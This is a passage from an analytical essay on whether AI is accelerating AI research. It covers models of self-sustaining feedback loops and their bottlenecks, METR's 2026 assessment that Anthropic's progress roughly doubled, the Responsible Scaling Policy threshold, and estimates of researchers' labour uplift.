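The reply is that AI can make its own data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, check automatically which attempts succeed, and learn from the result. Much of AI research can be checked in the same way, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether it helped. Patel and Han also relay a related point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in data came from testing which selections trained the best model, and that automated researchers could do this much faster.

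This is a good answer for the skills the feedback loop needs most. It is weaker for fields such as biology, where checking an answer may take a slow and expensive experiment. Patel and Han didn't test whether AI-written text can enlarge a general collection without making the model worse, which they consider a crucial open question. A shortage of data might therefore hold back other abilities while AI research accelerates.

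### Acceleration that stays narrow

Broad capability, Cunningham and colleagues' term for the abilities that make AI useful in the economy, can fall behind algorithmic efficiency if the link between them weakens quickly enough. Suppose the total elasticity of the research loop is 1.2, enough for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens its link to broad capability by 0.3%. Broad capability accelerates only if the elasticity minus this weakening exceeds one, and here it is $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is improving four times as fast as at the start, but broad capability is improving only half as fast as it was. The lab's customers could therefore barely see its self-sustaining acceleration.

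Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the link has not been weakening, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. This is only moderately reassuring, because it assumes that better algorithms act just like more compute, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict. A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one if, for example, an AI built to score well on research benchmarks discovered a way to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help almost everywhere.

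Unevenness can also stop the research loop itself, as in the growth spurts that end when the part AI can't improve comes to dominate the cost. If two necessary processes have efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$ and their costs add, Cunningham and colleagues write overall efficiency $A$ as

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose AI can improve only the process with efficiency $A_2$. A 1% gain in $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by 1% times $s$, where $s$ is that process's shrinking share of the total cost.

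Overall progress keeps accelerating only while

$$d + ks - (1 - s) > 1$$

where $d$ is the direct elasticity of further discovery to existing algorithms, $k$ is the strength of the route through AI, and $1-s$ is the rate at which the improving process loses its importance.

Suppose $d$ is 0.6, $k$ is 0.8, and the process that AI can improve starts at $90 of a $100 bill. The left side is then $0.6 + 0.72 - 0.1 = 1.22$, which is above one. Once AI has cut the $90 to $35, that process's share of the bill has fallen to 78% and the left side to one. The acceleration ends there, with the total bill at $45 and progress only about 12% faster than at the start. The bill keeps falling towards the $10 that AI can't reduce, but more and more slowly. So a loop that looks strong when AI can improve 90% of the work may stop accelerating after overall efficiency has little more than doubled.

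### Picking the low apples

AI may also be unable to find the deeper improvements even in the parts it can work on. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. If agents can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples (a different $\lambda$ from the one for duplicated effort), the share left on the tree is

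$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how quickly each finds the apples within reach.

Suppose an algorithm has 100 improvements left and agents can find 40 of them. People find about 10% of the remaining improvements per million dollars, and agents search for their 40 ten times as fast for the same money. The first million spent on agents finds 25 improvements, the second finds 9 and the third finds 3. The lab does best to switch to people after spending about $1.8 million on agents, when they have found 33 of their 40. People then find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per million dollars as before, so the agents give the lab a one-time gain but no lasting acceleration.

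A more capable generation of agents can find improvements that the previous one could not, which brings another jump in progress. The process sustains itself if each jump improves the next generation enough to make the following jump larger. For example, progress grows if every ten improvements make twelve new ones possible to find, and fades if they make only eight possible. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just too hard for the current agents. Such improvements could be plentiful far below human ability and scarce near it, or the other way round, so this model gives no reason to expect the threshold at human parity either.

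Evidence from the first half of 2026 fits the idea that AI is mostly finding the easy improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. It found about 20 that worked, all of which Karpathy had missed in his own tuning, and together they cut training time by about 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two of the AI-assisted records cut the time by roughly 1% each, while a new optimiser that people invented during the contest cut it by 21%.

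METR (2026) used the same contest to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents. A further 1% speed-up costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first gains cheaply but had nearly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that newer models could change the result. The expenditure-horizon model predicts that they will, but the size of the change is unknown.

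### Signs that a limit is taking hold

A lab short of chips for experiments would find few extra improvements by adding AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. Answers of 5%, 10% and 50% would point to strong complements, meaning that each adds little without more of the other. If doubling the researchers alone gave most of the benefit, chips would not yet be limiting progress.

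Measuring progress against an old model makes it easy to miss that the progress depends on large training runs. A better test is to compare each year's methods with the previous year's at several fixed sizes of training run. If the new methods do better only in the largest runs, progress will probably slow when growth in computing power slows.

To check for a data limit, someone could repeat Patel and Han's experiment every year and see whether the newest collections still add anything. Another warning sign would be rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and very little elsewhere. That would also suggest that the acceleration is narrow, especially if AI kept getting better at speeding up training while its performance on unrelated work improved no faster than before.

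A growth spurt nearing its end would show up in a lab's accounts. The processes that AI had improved most would make up a shrinking share of the lab's costs, and further large gains in them would barely change the total. Outsiders can't see those accounts, which is one reason Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour.

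If agents are finding only the easy improvements, progress should jump after each new model and then flatten, and running the same agent again on the same problem should yield little more. The repeat run is the better test, because frequent releases could blur the jumps into a smooth line. But if agents working without human help made a larger improvement in each generation than in the last, the loop would be sustaining itself despite the flat stretches.

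## Reading the speed-up measured so far

Outsiders can rarely check how fast a leading lab is moving, because nearly all the relevant data are private. The most thorough check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they had about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

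Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR added that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace.

### Two years of progress in one

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. Multiplying effective compute by a given factor adds roughly the same number of points each time, so if scores rise twice as fast, effective compute is growing at twice the exponential rate.

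The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in the individual models' scores. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later rise. Its models now solve so much of the benchmarks that the scores have less and less room to show further gains.

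When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the 1.9 is an artefact.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could argue from the public models alone for a single jump in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no other change of pace. The newer, unreleased internal models don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

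METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own researchers disagree about the causes. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

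Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

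METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so the redactions give little reason to doubt that progress has sped up. They are a bigger obstacle to assessing the feedback loop, because the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need these to calculate $r$, the returns to research effort, or to judge whether a limit is near.

### Anthropic's line at twice the old pace

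Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also be a plausible cause, so doubling the pace by buying more chips would not count.

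In the summer, Anthropic came at least close to a twofold speed-up. Its risk report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

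METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it than before, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

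In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

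This threshold is a policy choice, and Anthropic could reasonably have chosen 1.5 or 3 times the old pace, since nothing about the research changes between 1.9 and 2.1. The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. If that rate was 25% higher than METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure would be only a 1.6-fold rise by the policy's.

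Anthropic crossed its line well before human parity, since people still do the most important parts of training. The line is also separate from the sustaining threshold. A lab could cross the line with a single tool that doubles its pace and then never improves, while a lab with a self-sustaining loop could spend years at 1.2 times its old pace. The line is still useful for planning, because doubling the pace halves the time people have to prepare for the next models.

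### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra infers a labour uplift from METR's estimate, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.

If training runs keep growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the speed-up in effective compute. Let $s$ be the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, $P$ the overall speed-up and $x$ the speed-up in algorithms. Then

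$$(1-s) + sx = P$$

For $P = 2$, $x$ is 3 if algorithms normally account for half of progress, and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas form in which labour and experimental compute matter about equally for finding better algorithms. Multiplying labour by $U$ speeds up discovery by $\sqrt{U}$, so a speed-up of $x$ requires an uplift of $U = x^2$, or about 4 to 9.

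The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. This table applies the same two steps to METR's central estimate, the two values that would not have surprised METR, and the estimate for all developers.

| Overall speed-up | Labour uplift if algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress | Labour uplift if they supply half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 6.3 | 9 |
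| 3 times | 16 | 25 |

If AI accounts for only 80% of the doubling, the figures in the third row fall to about 5 and 7.

The last step allows for rising difficulty. A lab that finds ideas faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so the uplift that first doubled the pace won't keep it doubled. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift would be about ten, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of ten is as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one.

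A rough calculation shows how demanding this last step can be. Suppose that staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency normally all triple every year, which makes $r$ equal to one. To keep efficiency growing two and a half times as fast, research effort has to rise $3^{2.5}$-fold a year, or about 16-fold. With chips and labour weighted equally, the tripling of chips contributes a factor of 1.7, so labour has to contribute the other factor of 9, which takes 81 times as much labour. Hiring supplies a factor of 3 and AI has to supply the remaining factor of 27, so labour uplift has to double about every two and a half months. If uplift grows more slowly than that, efficiency growth starts to slow, even though uplift is still rising.

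### What staff report and what their code shows

Anthropic's staff report a speed-up close to Cotra's figure. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, where they voted with emoji, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Earlier answers were much lower. wunan cites a late-2025 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) in which heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. In March 2026 the median among staff was 4. Outside the company, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027.

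There are good reasons to distrust the size of these numbers. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's staff, who know that result, gave the lowest answers of any group in the 2026 survey. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the company's staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

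METR's attempt at a new trial had two problems, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the measured benefit downwards. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took. Trials may therefore now understate the uplift, while surveys may overstate it.

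Code output offers a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, estimated what it implies. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas form gives

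$$U = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The estimated uplift stays between about 2.75 and 3.1 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code and other work substitute for each other. If they substitute poorly, researchers finish their coding quickly and move to other work, so AI must have sped up coding by far more than 8 times to produce that much code in less time. If they substitute well, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI need only have sped it up about 4 times.

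The quality of the code makes more difference. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. He takes the 1.83 figure from METR's early trial and calls it sketchy. Staff may also be producing code that nobody would have bothered to write before. His central estimate is about 2.5.

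This is far below ten. Timing explains part of the gap, because Kwa's data end in June and Cotra's figure is for October. Output was also rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and then 8 times. But under Kwa's formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. If Cotra is right, AI must by now also be speeding up much of the other half of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

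Kwa and Cotra also measure the doubling differently. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 in the overall speed of research and development. Under this formula, doubling the overall speed requires an uplift of about 3.5, and an uplift of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. Cotra's figure is higher mostly because she also allows for ideas getting harder and for the training runs that AI doesn't speed up.

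Better surveys would help too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests asking employees who have thought hard about the question, and adjusting their answers for low-value tasks they wouldn't have done without AI. Its author would expect powerful AI far sooner if employees really were 4x more productive, so it matters a lot whether they judge their own productivity correctly.

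### How much each index point adds

Whether the loop sustains itself depends less on the size of the uplift than on how much each further gain in AI ability adds to it. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their three-factor condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. They took $r$ to be one. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that the capabilities index rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. On the scale that they use for capability, this makes the last factor 6.5, and the condition becomes

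$$1 \times p \times 6.5 > 1, \qquad p > 0.15$$

Gaining one index point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. When $r$ is one, the next improvement of the same size takes about 15% more work to find. So progress keeps speeding up only if an AI that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

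Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues used a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. If AI had raised their productivity fourfold by the spring of 2026, as the staff survey suggested, the average gain per point was

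$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9%. To average 15% over those 16 points, the uplift would have had to be more than ninefold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one half, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and the gain per point drops to about 4%. On the other hand, an average over 16 points would not show any recent rise in the gain per point, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more as AI improves.

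The later measurements give a rough check on whether that has happened. The index has probably been rising by at least a point a month lately, judging from those 16 points and METR's estimate of the faster pace since October 2025. On that assumption, the gain per point is as follows.

| Rise in labour uplift | Evidence | Index points | Gain per point if labour is all of research effort | Gain per point if it is half |
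|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Staff survey, from February 2025 | 16 | 9% | 4% |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | Code output, late 2025 to spring 2026 | 6 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 to 10 | Cotra's calculation, February 2025 to October 2026 | 20 | 12% | 6% |
| 4 to 12 | Staff survey and polls, March to October 2026 | 7 | 17% | 8% |

Only one of the eight percentages is above 15%, and it comes from comparing a survey with an emoji poll. If the index rose faster than a point a month, all the recent figures would be lower. The table is weak evidence that the loop has been strengthening, and no good reason to think the loop could already sustain itself.

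The 15% is itself uncertain, because it depends on $r$. If $r$ were 0.8, each point would have to add about 19%. If it were 1.9, the central estimate for language models when papers measure research effort, 8% would be enough, and the original 9% would already be over the line. (That estimate may be too high for a lab whose stock of chips has stopped growing.)

### What forecasters expected

Few forecasters expected a speed-up this early. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) gave 8%. Barely a year later, METR's central estimate was that benchmark scores at one company were improving twice as fast, and it would not have been surprised by three times. Both forecasts now look low, though this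 doesn't refute them, because they were about effective compute across the field rather than one company's benchmark scores.

People closer to the subject were also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Given this record, a prediction that not much will change next year deserves little confidence.

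The forecasts for the next few years are easy to misread because they are about different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. His forecast is about automation at close to human parity, which could happen without progress speeding up much. The writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. If that trend holds, AI would lead research there by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year.

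Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But it may not compound, and the calibration suggests that in September it was not yet strong enough to do so without outside help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's finding is relevant evidence from people who saw the internal data, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

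### Telling a one-off speed-up from a self-sustaining one

METR's estimate of 1.9 compares one slope before October 2025 with one slope after it, which is enough to show that the pace increased but not whether it is still increasing. The unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, so the index is either climbing steadily at a higher rate or getting steeper over time. Several more model generations would help to tell these apart. If the yearly gain on the index rises from 1.9 times the old rate to 2.5 and then to 3.5, a one-off improvement in tools is a poor explanation.

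Because ideas get harder to find, a lab that gained a fixed labour uplift from coding agents should see its progress slow towards the old rate over the following year or two. If the uplift levelled off and progress stayed at double the old rate anyway, ideas would have to be getting harder to find much more slowly than most estimates imply.

Growth in staff and chips makes both patterns harder to interpret, since a self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without that growth. METR's estimate that 80% of the present speed-up comes from AI doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because AI could also cause all of a one-time speed-up. Stronger evidence would be a lab that had to wait a year for a delayed data centre and still improved its algorithms faster each quarter.

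Total revenue across companies can also mislead, because its growth can speed up even when no single company's does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annual rate, 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, without either company having to grow faster. A capability trend that follows whichever lab is ahead can steepen in the same way when a faster-improving lab takes the lead, so a test for acceleration has to follow one lab at a time.

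A measurement of the speed-up should also use the dates when a lab's staff got each model, because that is when the model starts to speed up research. This can be long before the public launch, and some models are never released. METR had the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees. If the time between these dates keeps shrinking while the improvement from each model to the next stays as large, the loop is running faster. Public launch dates could get closer together just because a company had decided to release its models sooner.

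The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial of how extra AI capability affects productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues would like to see. A lab could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing power for every team, and compare the improvements they find. This would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's later trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. If the newer model scores three points higher on the index and its teams get 20% more done, the gain is about 6% per point, well short of 15%. If they get 60% more done, the gain is 17% per point. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain was rising, and a lab could start with models it already has.
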